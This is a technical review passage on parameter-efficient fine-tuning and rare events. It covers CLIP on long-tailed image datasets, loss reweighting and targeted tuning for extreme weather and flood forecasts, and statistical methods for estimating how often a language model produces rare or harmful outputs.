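The explanation fits Places-LT better than ImageNet-LT. On Places-LT, 10.9 of the 15.2 points separating the methods at test time come from a wider gap between training and test accuracy. On ImageNet-LT, 16.1 of the 19.4 points were already present in training accuracy, so full fine-tuning had not completely learned the rare training images. At a higher learning rate, it recognised 86.0% of those images but only 43.4% of the test images. The best learning rate apparently balanced underfitting the rare classes against overfitting them.

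The damage is also avoidable, since a model can change all its weights and still do well on rare classes. Shi and colleagues' comparison includes BALLAD, an earlier method that fully fine-tunes CLIP, then freezes it and trains a small linear adapter on data resampled to favour rare classes. BALLAD scored 69.8% on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT, against 71.7% for the 2025 version of light tuning without its test-time averaging over image crops. Light tuning still takes much less compute, because it trained for five passes through the data, compared with BALLAD's 60.

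### When the features have to change

Even before fine-tuning, CLIP could recognise many of the classes in ImageNet-LT and Places-LT. It does far worse on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 8,142 species with between two and 1,000 training photographs each. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* that CLIP without fine-tuning identified about 4% of the iNaturalist photographs correctly.

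In Shi and colleagues' original experiments, a linear probe reached 62.1% on the rare species, full fine-tuning 72.7% and light tuning 81.1%. Full fine-tuning beat the probe by more than ten points, so the features had to change, and light tuning's higher score shows that a small update was enough.

CLIP's features were useful for telling species apart even though CLIP itself scored only 4%, since the probe used exactly those features. CLIP's main weakness was probably in matching species names to pictures, which the probe could learn from labelled examples. A low score from a model without further training is therefore weak evidence that pretraining contained nothing relevant.

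Later work has mostly built on this approach. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) describes a general move from retraining whole models to PEFT, and *Unleashing the Power of Vision-Language Models for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Visual Recognition* (2025) extends the problem to images with several labels. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) both compares against Shi and colleagues' method and adds to it.

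### Rare in tuning but common in pretraining

A class with only five images in ImageNet-LT may have had many more in CLIP's pretraining data. Researchers made the dataset by removing photographs from ordinary ImageNet classes, and many of those classes are everyday objects with plenty of pictures on the web.

The label "rare" can be misleading, as in Places-LT. Before tuning, CLIP scored 45.9% on the dataset's rare classes and 37.5% on its common ones. A tuning method that leaves CLIP mostly unchanged therefore starts with an 8.4-point advantage on the rare classes.

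To separate the two kinds of rarity, Chen and colleagues grouped classes by their number of tuning images, and again by an estimate of how common each class had been in pretraining. They then tuned CLIP with AdaptFormer and with learned visual prompts. Classes that were rare on both counts did worst. The logit-adjusted loss largely corrected the imbalance in the tuning data but not the one from pretraining. It lowered accuracy on classes that had many tuning images but were rare in pretraining.

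Chen and colleagues suggest that PEFT preserves the imbalance because it freezes the weights that contain it. Their experiments don't include full fine-tuning, so they can't show whether a larger update would have removed more of it. Because the pretraining data was unavailable, they inferred each class's frequency from the model's predictions on validation images before tuning. This method gives a low estimate for any class the model predicts too seldom, so the low accuracy on those classes before tuning is partly a result of how frequency was estimated. The fact that accuracy stayed low after tuning is more informative.

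Adding the untuned model's corrected scores to the tuned model's scores raised accuracy on the classes rarest in the tuning data by about one point on both ImageNet-LT and Places-LT. Building the same correction into training didn't help.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that accuracy on a concept rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency in the pretraining data, and that accuracy is much lower for concepts with a count of zero. If a hundred examples give 30% accuracy and a thousand give 40%, reaching 50% would take about ten thousand. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's accuracy is below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake, although its overall accuracy is between 60% and 80%.

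A language model that succeeds on rare classes is therefore most like the cyclone models that had seen strong storms in other oceans. It has few examples of a class in the fine-tuning dataset but may have seen many elsewhere. Predicting a 7.5-metre crest on a river is a different problem if the model's pretraining data contains no comparable flood, because light tuning then has no knowledge from earlier examples to preserve.

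Researchers could narrow the difference by testing classes that are rare in both the pretraining and tuning data. If the pretraining data is public, as it is for OpenCLIP models trained on the LAION collection, they could count how often each class appears in the captions. They would then tune the model on five images per class, for both common and uncommon classes. If light tuning beat full fine-tuning by 20 points on the common classes but did no better on the uncommon ones, its advantage would come mainly from preserving pretrained knowledge. An equal advantage on both would suggest that light tuning also helps a model learn from few examples.

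### Detecting unusual inputs

Unusual inputs and rare outputs are separate problems for language models. Suppose a bank tunes a model to sort customers' questions into 50 categories. A question about a broken washing machine is an unusual input, and the model should flag it instead of forcing it into a category. A rare output is an answer that the model almost never gives, such as a dangerous instruction in reply to an ordinary question, and a model that flags every unusual input can still produce one.

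In *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models of several sizes detect unusual inputs. They compared full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors that the model reads alongside the text. Language models have changed greatly since 2023, so anyone choosing a method today should repeat the comparison on a current model.

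To do so, the bank could withhold five of its 50 categories from tuning and mix questions from them into the test set. The tuned model gives each question a score for how unusual it seems, for example one minus the probability of its most likely category. A common measure of how well the score works is the chance that a randomly chosen unusual question scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 50% for guessing. Questions from the withheld categories are a harder test than questions about washing machines because they still concern banking.

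Tuning can make a model more accurate on unusual inputs but worse at detecting that they are unusual. If it makes the model more confident about everything, the model may classify more questions correctly but flag fewer of the strange ones. Shi and colleagues' image results suggest that a distance-based detector could also wrongly flag new images of a known but rare class as foreign to the dataset if they lie far from the training cluster.

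As with warnings of extreme events, most of even a good detector's alarms will be false if unusual inputs are rare enough.

### Why plain sampling fails for rare outputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model can process billions a day. An output with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear in the test but would occur about a thousand times per billion queries. A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

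To measure how often a model produces a rare output, developers need to see that output several times. If its probability is p, the standard error of the estimate after n samples is about 1/√(np) of the true value. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of the true value therefore takes about 100 million samples.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making the output more common and then correcting for the change. The tester draws text x from an altered distribution p* instead of the model's own distribution p, and gives each sample the weight

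w(x) = p(x) / p*(x)

The average of w(x) over all samples, counting zero for those without the rare output, estimates its probability under the original model.

A toy language model shows how many samples this saves. Suppose it writes six-word sentences, and each word independently has a 10% chance of being long. All six words are long in about one sentence in a million. The tester alters the model so that each word has a 50% chance of being long. Now about one sentence in 64 has only long words, and each such sentence has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064. Multiplying 1/64 by 0.000064 gives the original rate of one in a million.

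| Chance that each word is long | Share of samples with the rare output | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (original model) | 0.0001% | 100 million |
| 50% | 1.6% | 6,300 |
| 90% | 53% | 88 |

The strongest alteration looks best here only because the rare output can happen in just one way. Suppose the tester wants to estimate the rate of hard-to-read sentences, which can result from long words or missing punctuation. If the altered model makes sentences hard to read only by using long words, the tester may never see the ones with missing punctuation. The estimate will then be too low, but its small standard error will make it look reliable.

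### The Markov-chain method

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to complete passages of text. They alter, or tilt, the model's distribution with a measurable property φ, such as reading difficulty:

p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) p(x) / Z(λ)

The number λ sets how strongly the tilt favours high or low values of φ, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. In the toy model, φ is the number of long words. Setting λ to −ln 9, or about −2.2, multiplies the odds that each word is long by nine, which raises the probability from 10% to 50%.

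Real words depend on the words before them, and calculating Z(λ) exactly would mean adding up every possible passage. Dorman and colleagues therefore can't sample from the tilted distribution directly. Their method reaches it through a chain of small revisions:

1. Generate an ordinary passage and measure φ.
2. Pick a random point in the passage, keep everything before it and let the model write a new ending.
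3. If the new version has a φ that the tilt favours more, keep it. Otherwise, keep it with probability e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)), or retain the old version and count that again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, then strengthen the tilt and continue from the current passage.
5. Discard the early part of each stage, and any stage in which separate chains still disagree.
6. Combine the remaining passages and reweight them to match the original model.

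With the tilt in the toy example, a revision that removes one long word has a one-in-nine chance of replacing the old version. The original model generates all the text, and the tilt affects only which passages stay in the chain.

The last step needs the unknown values of Z. A technique from computational chemistry called MBAR estimates them all together from the overlap between stages. If passages of a given difficulty appear under both a weak tilt and a strong one, how often they appear under each shows how the two values of Z compare. The weight of a passage is then

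w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ αⱼ e^(−λⱼφ(x)) / Z(λⱼ)

where αⱼ is the share of samples from stage j.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They generated 100 tokens from the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. Their main measure was the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences and roughly indicates the school level needed to read a text. They used about 400 million tokens for the chains and about as many for plain sampling.

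Plain sampling produced few or no passages at the extremes. The chain method could estimate probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates. Dorman and colleagues calculated those intervals by resampling whole chains, as the hydrologist resamples whole floods, because successive passages share much of their text and aren't independent.

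That correlation also makes the reduction in samples smaller in the toy example. If successive samples had a correlation of 0.98, the tester would need about 99 times as many samples, or 620,000 instead of 6,300. Plain sampling would still need 160 times as many as that.

The tail estimates remain rough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

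The chains also produced many passages that scored highest for reading difficulty only because they repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the index counts as a very long word. This was unexpected, and a tester who looked only at the probabilities would have counted these passages as sophisticated prose.

A yes-or-no property, such as whether an answer is harmful, can't guide the chain, because nearly every passage scores zero and almost no revision scores higher than another. The tester needs a graded substitute that rises as an answer gets closer to being harmful. This substitute is only needed to guide the sampling, and the final count can still use the original yes-or-no judgement.

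### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

The chain method estimates a rate for one or a few prompts. Users write millions of different prompts, and most of the risk may come from a small number of them. Jones and colleagues use a much smaller set of prompts to estimate how risky the worst ones will be.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces the unwanted output. This can be measured even for a prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000. The paper converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. It then fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high, and extends the line to estimate the highest scores in larger sets of prompts.

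On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent of the highest probability by a constant. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, so the line predicts:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
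| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose probability of producing an unwanted output exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one unwanted output when the model answers every prompt once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 probability of producing an unwanted output.

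They tested the forecasts on harmful outputs from several Claude models, with up to 100,000 generated prompts per topic. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time, because typical prompts determined the shape of the curve and their scores were little help in predicting the worst ones.

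For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A model can express the same content in many ways, so this understates how often it produces that content. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers repeatedly and searched them for keywords. In three of four cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's rate would exceed 50%.

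Fitting a straight line assumes a particular shape for the tail, as setting ξ to zero does in the flood formula, and ten points are only a weak check on that assumption. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so the line no longer applies if users find a new way of asking. Jones and colleagues left such shifts to later work and tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude.

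### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Dorman and colleagues note that newly trained language models often produce undesirable outputs, and that later training makes those outputs rare. A developer who then applies LoRA for a harmless purpose could make them more common again without noticing, because they barely affect average performance.

If tuning raises the chance of a long word in the toy model only slightly, from 10% to 11.2%, the rate of sentences made entirely of long words doubles. With plain sampling, a tester would need about 24 million sentences from each model for an 80% chance of detecting that doubling at the 5% significance level. The 50% alteration would reduce this to about 2,500 sentences from each.

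A fair comparison uses the same prompts, sampling settings and output measure for both models, all chosen before tuning. Some prompts should resemble the tuning data and others should not, because tuning may change the rate of rare outputs in only one group. The developer should also tune a second copy with full fine-tuning until it matches the LoRA model on the intended task. Otherwise, LoRA could look safer just because it had learned less.

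For each prompt, the developer estimates the probability before and after tuning and takes the ratio. The developer should compute the confidence interval by resampling whole prompts, and should repeat the tuning with several seeds.

A developer with access to both models' probabilities can use samples from the original model to estimate how often the tuned model produces a rare output. To do this, the developer weights each rare passage from the original model by its probability after tuning divided by its probability before. This works well while the models are similar, but it misses passages that only the tuned model is likely to write, so the developer should also sample from the tuned model and check that the two estimates agree. If they don't, the developer can create intermediate models with LoRA by multiplying the correction BA by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and MBAR could combine samples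 from all of them.

Extrapolation is less suitable for finding small changes. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average, mostly because of a few very large errors. Some of that error would cancel if the original and tuned models answered the same prompts, but a doubling of the forecast after tuning would still be weak evidence of a real change. The developer could use extrapolation to choose which kinds of prompt to examine, then measure those directly.

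Neither team compared a model before and after PEFT. Dorman and colleagues studied how one model behaves at its extremes. Jones and colleagues included two Claude models and their base versions, but used all four to test the accuracy of the forecasts.

A first test could use TinyStories-8M, which takes little compute to tune. A researcher could tune it on a new set of simple stories, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and repeat the readability measurements on the original and both tuned models. If LoRA left the rate of unreadable passages unchanged while full fine-tuning raised it, that would be direct evidence that a small update can preserve the tail of a language model's outputs. The opposite result would be just as useful, because average story quality could be the same for both tuned models and hide the difference.

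## Training on the extremes: reweighting, targeted tuning and their costs

If the tuned model handles ordinary days well but misses the withheld flood, the hydrologist can try to make floods count for more in training. Some ways of doing this improve the forecasts, while others only make the model predict floods more often, without making it better at identifying which days will flood.

### Why common losses give low forecasts

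Training minimises a measure of error called the loss. Squared error favours the mean outcome and absolute error favours the median, both of which are far below a rare flood. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* that if forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, squared error is lowest when the forecasts vary only 60% as much as the outcomes.

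Suppose river levels follow a normal distribution, and an event is a level more than two standard deviations above average. One model minimises squared error. A second makes the same forecasts but stretches them until they vary as much as the river does. Over 10,000 days with 228 events, they would produce these results:

| | Squared error | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest squared error | 0.64 | 2 | 2 | 226 |
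| Stretched to full variability | 0.80 | 55 | 173 | 173 |

The stretched forecasts catch far more events but contain no new information. The hydrologist could get the same 228 warnings from the first model by issuing one whenever its forecast exceeds 1.2 standard deviations instead of two. Using the validation floods to choose a lower warning level requires no retraining, so it is worth trying first.

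*A Study on Monthly Marine Heatwave Forecasts in New Zealand* (2025) compared several losses and found that a network trained on squared error did not predict extreme sea temperatures accurately. Training on absolute error made the network even less sensitive to heatwaves. Giving extremes extra weight in the squared error slightly improved threat scores, with a similar average error.

### Weighting and resampling

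Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples by a chosen factor. Suppose that on one kind of day, the river has a 10% chance of reaching six metres and otherwise stays at three. The best forecast for such days depends on the weight given to floods:

| Weight on flood days | Best forecast, squared error | Best forecast, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 m | 3 m |
| 3 | 3.75 m | 3 m |
| 5 | 4.07 m | 3 m |
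| 20 | 5.07 m | 6 m |

With squared error, the forecast rises gradually as the weight increases, passing the four-metre flood threshold at a weight of 4.5. With absolute error, it stays at three metres until the weight reaches nine, then jumps to six metres. In both cases, every day of this kind gets the same forecast, so once it passes four metres, nine out of ten warnings are false.

Sampling flood days more often has the same average effect as giving them more weight, but it makes training steadier. If the model trains on random batches of 32 days, 88% of batches contain none of the thirty flood days, so a large weight causes occasional, very large updates. Oversampling puts some flood days in every batch. But if they make up half of each batch, the model sees each flood day about 242 times for every pass through the ordinary days and can easily memorise it.

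Moderate weights worked best in HRRRCast, a network of about 50 million parameters that forecasts US weather on a three-kilometre grid. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) raised the weight smoothly from 1 for common values to 3 for the most extreme rain and radar reflectivity, a measure of storm intensity. In trials on a six-kilometre version, this improved scores for heavy rain and strong storms. They trained the network from scratch, so the results apply to PEFT only by analogy.

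A maximum weight of 5 did about as well as 3 for rain but was generally worse for reflectivity, and it made the overall distribution of forecasts less realistic. Uncapped weights produced unrealistically large rain and reflectivity values. Some short-range rain models use weights of up to 800. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that models trained only on areas around active storms may need little or no extra weight, because their data already contain many extremes.

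### Changing the loss itself

To remove the incentive to shrink uncertain forecasts, Subich and colleagues split squared error at each spatial scale into two parts, one for mismatch in amplitude and one for lack of correlation. In ordinary squared error, the second part gets smaller when the forecast is weaker. They changed that part so that weakening the forecast no longer helps. In the example above, the new loss is 0.96 for the weaker forecasts and 0.80 for the stretched ones, which reverses the ranking.

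They then fine-tuned GraphCast with this loss, which improved its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface wind. The tuning took 26.2 GPU-days, compared with about a GPU-year to train similar models from scratch. The loss doesn't depend on how many parameters can change, so it could also work with LoRA. But it also restores variability at every scale in ordinary weather, and when a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, sharpening it raises the squared error.

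For models that output probabilities, adding threshold-weighted CRPS to ordinary CRPS emphasises the tail without rewarding false confidence. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* compares this approach with directly penalising poor tail calibration. Its models correct wind-speed forecasts at 124 UK weather stations, and it counts winds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme. Positive figures below are improvements over the same model trained with CRPS alone.

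| Model | Added to the loss | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

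The 187% loss was a small absolute change; the percentage is large because the linear model was already well calibrated overall. The gain in the tail was larger in absolute terms. The two additions also work on different scales, so the table doesn't compare them at equal strength. Even so, threshold-weighted CRPS is the safer first choice, because it improved the tail by 45–49% in all three models with little loss elsewhere.

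The researchers also trained the neural network 100 times with different random starts. CRPS hardly varied, but tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor. A second round of tuning with either addition made the networks much more alike in the tail. A hydrologist who tunes once and checks only CRPS could therefore get a badly calibrated tail by chance.

### A second round on extremes alone

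ReFine combines reweighting with further tuning on extremes. In *Boosting Time Series Prediction of Extreme Events by Reweighting and Fine-tuning*, Shi, Shirali and Narasimhan (2024) tested it on hourly data for Beijing air pollution, the climate of Jena in Germany, Spanish electricity, and water levels in South Florida. They defined extremes as the top 5% of values, using rainfall for the Florida data and the forecast quantity for the others. Their model was a small network with eight hidden layers, not a large pretrained one.

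The first stage learns a weight for each training example. It takes a trial step and measures the error on a validation set of extremes only. Examples get more weight if their gradients would reduce that error, and none if their gradients would increase it. An ordinary day on which the river rises fast could therefore get more weight than a flood day with a faulty reading. The second stage freezes the early layers and trains the later ones on extremes alone, which makes it a simple form of PEFT.

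The table shows mean absolute errors on the extreme test cases.

| Forecast quantity | No weights | Trained only on extremes | Learned weights | Learned weights, then second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | 3.82 | 4.95 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Vapour pressure | 3.11 | 3.26 | 2.75 | 2.66 |
| Air pollution | 37.76 | 47.50 | 35.18 | 34.54 |
| Electricity load | 1,519 | 2,054 | 1,129 | 1,142 |
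| Water level | 0.127 | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.103 |

Learned weights reduced the error by 7–26% and beat the best of six other forecasting models, including LSTM and Transformer networks, by 5–19%. The second stage added at most 3.3% and made electricity load forecasts slightly worse. It helped more after two simpler weighting rules, by up to 8%. Training only on extremes from the start was 5–36% worse than training on everything, so the ordinary cases contained information that the model needed.

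Shi and colleagues aimed to improve forecasts of extremes without harming ordinary forecasts, but they report errors only for the extreme cases. Because of the forecaster's dilemma, some of the gain may come from a general upward shift in the forecasts. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) warns against focusing only on extremes in either training or testing. Errors on the ordinary test days, which make up most of the data, would show whether ReFine made forecasts worse on those days.

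### Tuning only where the model fails

Target Concept Tuning (TaCT) is designed to avoid this drawback by making the changed parameters take effect only under certain conditions, whereas selection by Fisher score limits which parameters can change. In *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied TaCT to Baguan, a pretrained global weather model from Alibaba that forecasts six hours at a time.

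The method has three steps:

1. **Separate the features.** Each patch of the weather map has a vector of numbers inside the model, in which many patterns overlap. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild that vector from a list of 15,360 features, with at most 320 active at once.
2. **Find the features linked to failures.** The researchers took 438 time steps from 2021 with active tropical cyclones. For each, they searched for the smallest change to the active features that would bring the forecast closer to what happened. The features that needed the largest changes on average became the targets.
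3. **Add a gated update.** An adapter or LoRA correction is trained at one layer and takes effect only in patches where at least one target feature exceeds a threshold.

If h is a patch's vector and f(h) is the learned correction, the model uses

h + g × f(h)

The gate, g, is 1 when a target feature is strong enough and 0 otherwise. Ordinary LoRA is equivalent to keeping g at 1.

Ren and colleagues tested the model on cyclones from 2022 in three ocean basins. The errors below are for the pressure at the storm's centre, in pascals. All the methods were trained on the same cyclone data.

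| Basin | Untouched | LoRA | Adapter | TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | 132.1 | 124.2 | 123.3 | 119.2 |
| Western Pacific | 82.1 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.9 |
| Eastern Pacific | 67.7 | 65.1 | 64.6 | 63.5 |
| Average | 94.0 | 89.2 | 88.7 | 86.5 |

TaCT reduced the average error by 7.9% and LoRA by 5.0%, so plain LoRA achieved almost two thirds of TaCT's gain. The paper doesn't give the lead time for these scores, but an average error below one hectopascal suggests it was short, probably six hours. At 72 hours, the paper reports that TaCT reduced pressure error by 9.3% and wind error by 4.8%.

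TaCT's average varied between 84.8 and 87.8 over three random seeds. Its worst seed still beat the reported LoRA and adapter scores, though it beat the adapter by only about one pascal. The comparison doesn't include full fine-tuning, so it doesn't test the paper's claim that full fine-tuning must trade accuracy on common cases against accuracy on rare ones.

The choice of features mattered. With randomly chosen features, the error was 93.9, almost the same as without tuning. Choosing the features that were more active near cyclones than elsewhere gave an error of 88.1 and achieved about four fifths of TaCT's gain. A developer could try that version first, since it doesn't need the search for small changes.

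### Does TaCT preserve general skill?

Ren and colleagues support this claim with global 72-hour forecasts. The error in the height of the 850-hectopascal pressure level fell by 2 units with TaCT and rose by 4 with LoRA. The temperature error at that level didn't change with TaCT and rose by 0.1 with LoRA. These results favour TaCT, but a global average is a weak test of a method that leaves most of the map unchanged. If the gate opened on 1% of patches and made the forecasts there 10% worse, the global error would rise by only about 0.1%.

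The gate also isn't specific to cyclones. According to the language model used to interpret the target features, one appears to represent waves in the mid-latitude westerlies and another the edge of the polar vortex. Both can be active when there is no cyclone. The correction can then spread, because later layers combine neighbouring patches and a 72-hour forecast feeds the model's output back into it eleven times.

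Scoring only observed storms also misses any false cyclones in the forecasts. A stronger test would divide the patches into four groups, according to whether the gate was open and whether a cyclone was present. Harm is most likely in the group with an open gate and no cyclone. The evaluation should also count forecast cyclones that never formed, and include full fine-tuning in both tests.

### Signs that a remedy has gone wrong

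The simplest check for false alarms is the number of forecast events divided by the number observed. If weighting raises this ratio from 0.6 to 1.0, it has corrected a bias, but a rise from 1.0 to 1.6 means the model now forecasts too many floods. The hydrologist should also check the ratio before tuning. *TailWeather* reports that leading weather models tend to forecast too few temperature extremes but too many wind extremes one day ahead, so extra weight on strong winds could increase that excess.

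A ratio of 1.0 doesn't show that the warnings fall on the right days. The hydrologist should compare precision at equal recall, for example by setting each model's cut-off so that it catches 80% of flood days. If the original and weighted models then have the same precision, weighting has only moved the warning level.

Testing for lost calibration takes two checks. The first is the tail check of how often floods occur and how high they rise. The second covers all days. For each day, the hydrologist finds the probability that the model gave to the river being at or below its observed level, and these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a remedy improves the results of the first check but worsens those of the second, it has made ordinary forecasts less trustworthy.

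Memorisation shows up as a growing gap between floods used in tuning and floods held back for validation. These invented errors, in centimetres, show how a second round on flood days might go:

| Passes through the flood days | Tuning floods | Validation flood | Ordinary days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 85 | 10 |
| 5 | 45 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 70 | 14 |
| 100 | 3 | 95 | 25 |

Stopping after around five passes works best. By 20, the model is still improving on the floods it has seen but getting worse on everything else. The hydrologist should repeat this with each available flood. If only ordinary days get worse, mixing some of them back into the second round may help. With LoRA, another quick option is to shrink the correction, as in weight averaging.

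### When new data will help more

Reweighting is most useful when the model already ranks days well but its forecasts are too low. If a model can't distinguish flood days from similar ordinary ones, changing the loss can only exchange misses for false alarms.

On 1,000 days when the river has a 10% chance of reaching six metres, a weight of 5 produces a flood warning every day, with 100 hits and 900 false alarms. The hydrologist could instead add soil moisture to the inputs. Suppose the soil is wet on 150 of those days, including 90 of the 100 flood days. With ordinary squared error and no weights, the best forecast is then 4.8 metres on wet days and 3.04 on dry ones. The model warns only on the wet days, with 90 hits and 60 false alarms.

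The wildfire-smoke models had this kind of gap in their inputs, because they used only past smoke levels. Changing the loss could not give them information about a coming wind shift, so adding wind forecasts and fire locations would probably help more than further tuning. *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* describes a similar limit in weather models adapted to predict ocean productivity, which have to infer biology from related physical conditions because their pretraining included none.

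To find out whether more floods would help, the hydrologist can tune on one, two, three and then four floods, testing on the fifth each time and averaging the error over different choices of floods. If the error is still falling at four, floods from similar rivers or older records are likely to be worth collecting. If it levels off while still high, more floods of the same kind won't help much, and the hydrologist should look for missing inputs or a different kind of flood. For example, a model tuned on snowmelt floods could learn something from rain-driven floods that it couldn't learn from snowmelt floods, however heavily the hydrologist weighted them.

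## Methods that choose which parameters to train, and how to detect overfitting to extremes

Reweighting gives floods more influence over the values of the trained parameters. In selection methods, the tuning data also determine which parameters training can change. If one unusual flood dominates that choice, the model can start to overfit before training changes any weights.

### From one mask per task to one mask per batch

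Selection methods commonly rank parameters by Fisher score, the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood over a set of examples. Two methods from 2021 calculate the scores only once. FISH Mask, from *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, selects the k highest-scoring parameters before training and always trains the new output layer too. One version of Child-Tuning, from *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*, also selects the highest-scoring parameters at the start. It keeps the same selection throughout training because repeatedly scoring every parameter would take more compute.

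Scoring before training can go wrong when the output layer is new. In the earlier river model, the output weight starts at zero, so the weights on snowmelt and rain have no effect on the forecast and both score zero. The hydrologist can avoid this by training the output layer before calculating the mask. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* reports that scores are still a good guide to importance when the output layer is random instead of zero.

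FISH Mask needs only a fairly small sample of examples, which is convenient for ordinary tasks. But if only 30 of 7,300 days have floods, a random sample of 128 days has a 59% chance of including no flood days, so chance determines whether floods affect the mask.

WeatherPEFT chooses a new mask for every batch. Cao and colleagues argue that a mask fixed before training can't adjust to the changing relations between weather variables. Their procedure has five steps:

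1. Run a batch through the model and calculate the gradient for every parameter in its main body.
2. Square the gradients to get the Fisher scores for that batch.
3. Add a random number to each score. These numbers are uniform between zero and an upper limit that falls steadily to zero over the course of training.
4. Update only the parameters with the highest totals, between 0.1% and 4% of the main body.
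5. Start again with the next batch.

In symbols, the total for one parameter at step n of T is

F + γ(1 − n/T)u

where F is the Fisher score, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is the starting limit, normally 0.2. Early in tuning, some gradients are large for accidental reasons. Cao and colleagues add the noise so that the method doesn't keep selecting parameters because of those accidents.

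### When noise decides the ranking

The published formula adds noise of a fixed size to the squared gradients without rescaling them first, even though their size depends on the model and the loss. If the code doesn't rescale them either, the noise could mostly determine which parameters are trained.

Suppose the gradient over 1.26 billion parameters has a total length of 1, a common upper limit in training. The squared gradients then sum to 1 and average about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the noise at the start goes up to 0.2. With a 0.1% mask, noise alone gives each parameter a 0.1% chance of selection. To double that chance, a parameter needs a squared gradient of 0.0002. At most 5,000 parameters can have one that large, but the mask selects 1.26 million. In a run of 3,400 steps, even at the last step that has noise, a parameter would need a squared gradient about 74 times the average to double its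 chance.

The real gradients may be much larger, or the code may rescale them, so anyone using the method should check before interpreting its masks. A simple check is to record, for each batch, the share of selected parameters that would also have been selected without noise. If that share is close to 0.1%, the selection is effectively random.

A published result on the rainfall task is consistent with a noise-driven mask, although it also has another explanation. Cao and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.2 to 1, and the SEEPS error score at 12 hours stayed between 0.368 and 0.376. They suggest that γ matters little because the noise fades anyway. But γ would also matter little if the noise already decides the ranking of parameters, because raising γ from 0.2 to 1 makes all the noise five times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged.

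The other result comes from downscaling, which turns a coarse global weather map into one four times as fine. Removing the noise raised the temperature error from 1.119 to 1.130 degrees with a 0.1% mask, and from 0.916 to 0.954 with a 4% mask. The errors in wind, upper-air temperature and pressure height also rose in both cases. Cao and colleagues conclude that noise stabilises the selection. The noise could also help by spreading the updates over more parameters, and distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with purely random masks. The gains from noise are small, each comes from one reported run, and the task is not specifically about extremes.

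### How many parameters change in total

Cao and colleagues report the number of parameters that training can update in one batch. If the mask changes between batches, training can update more parameters than this over the whole run.

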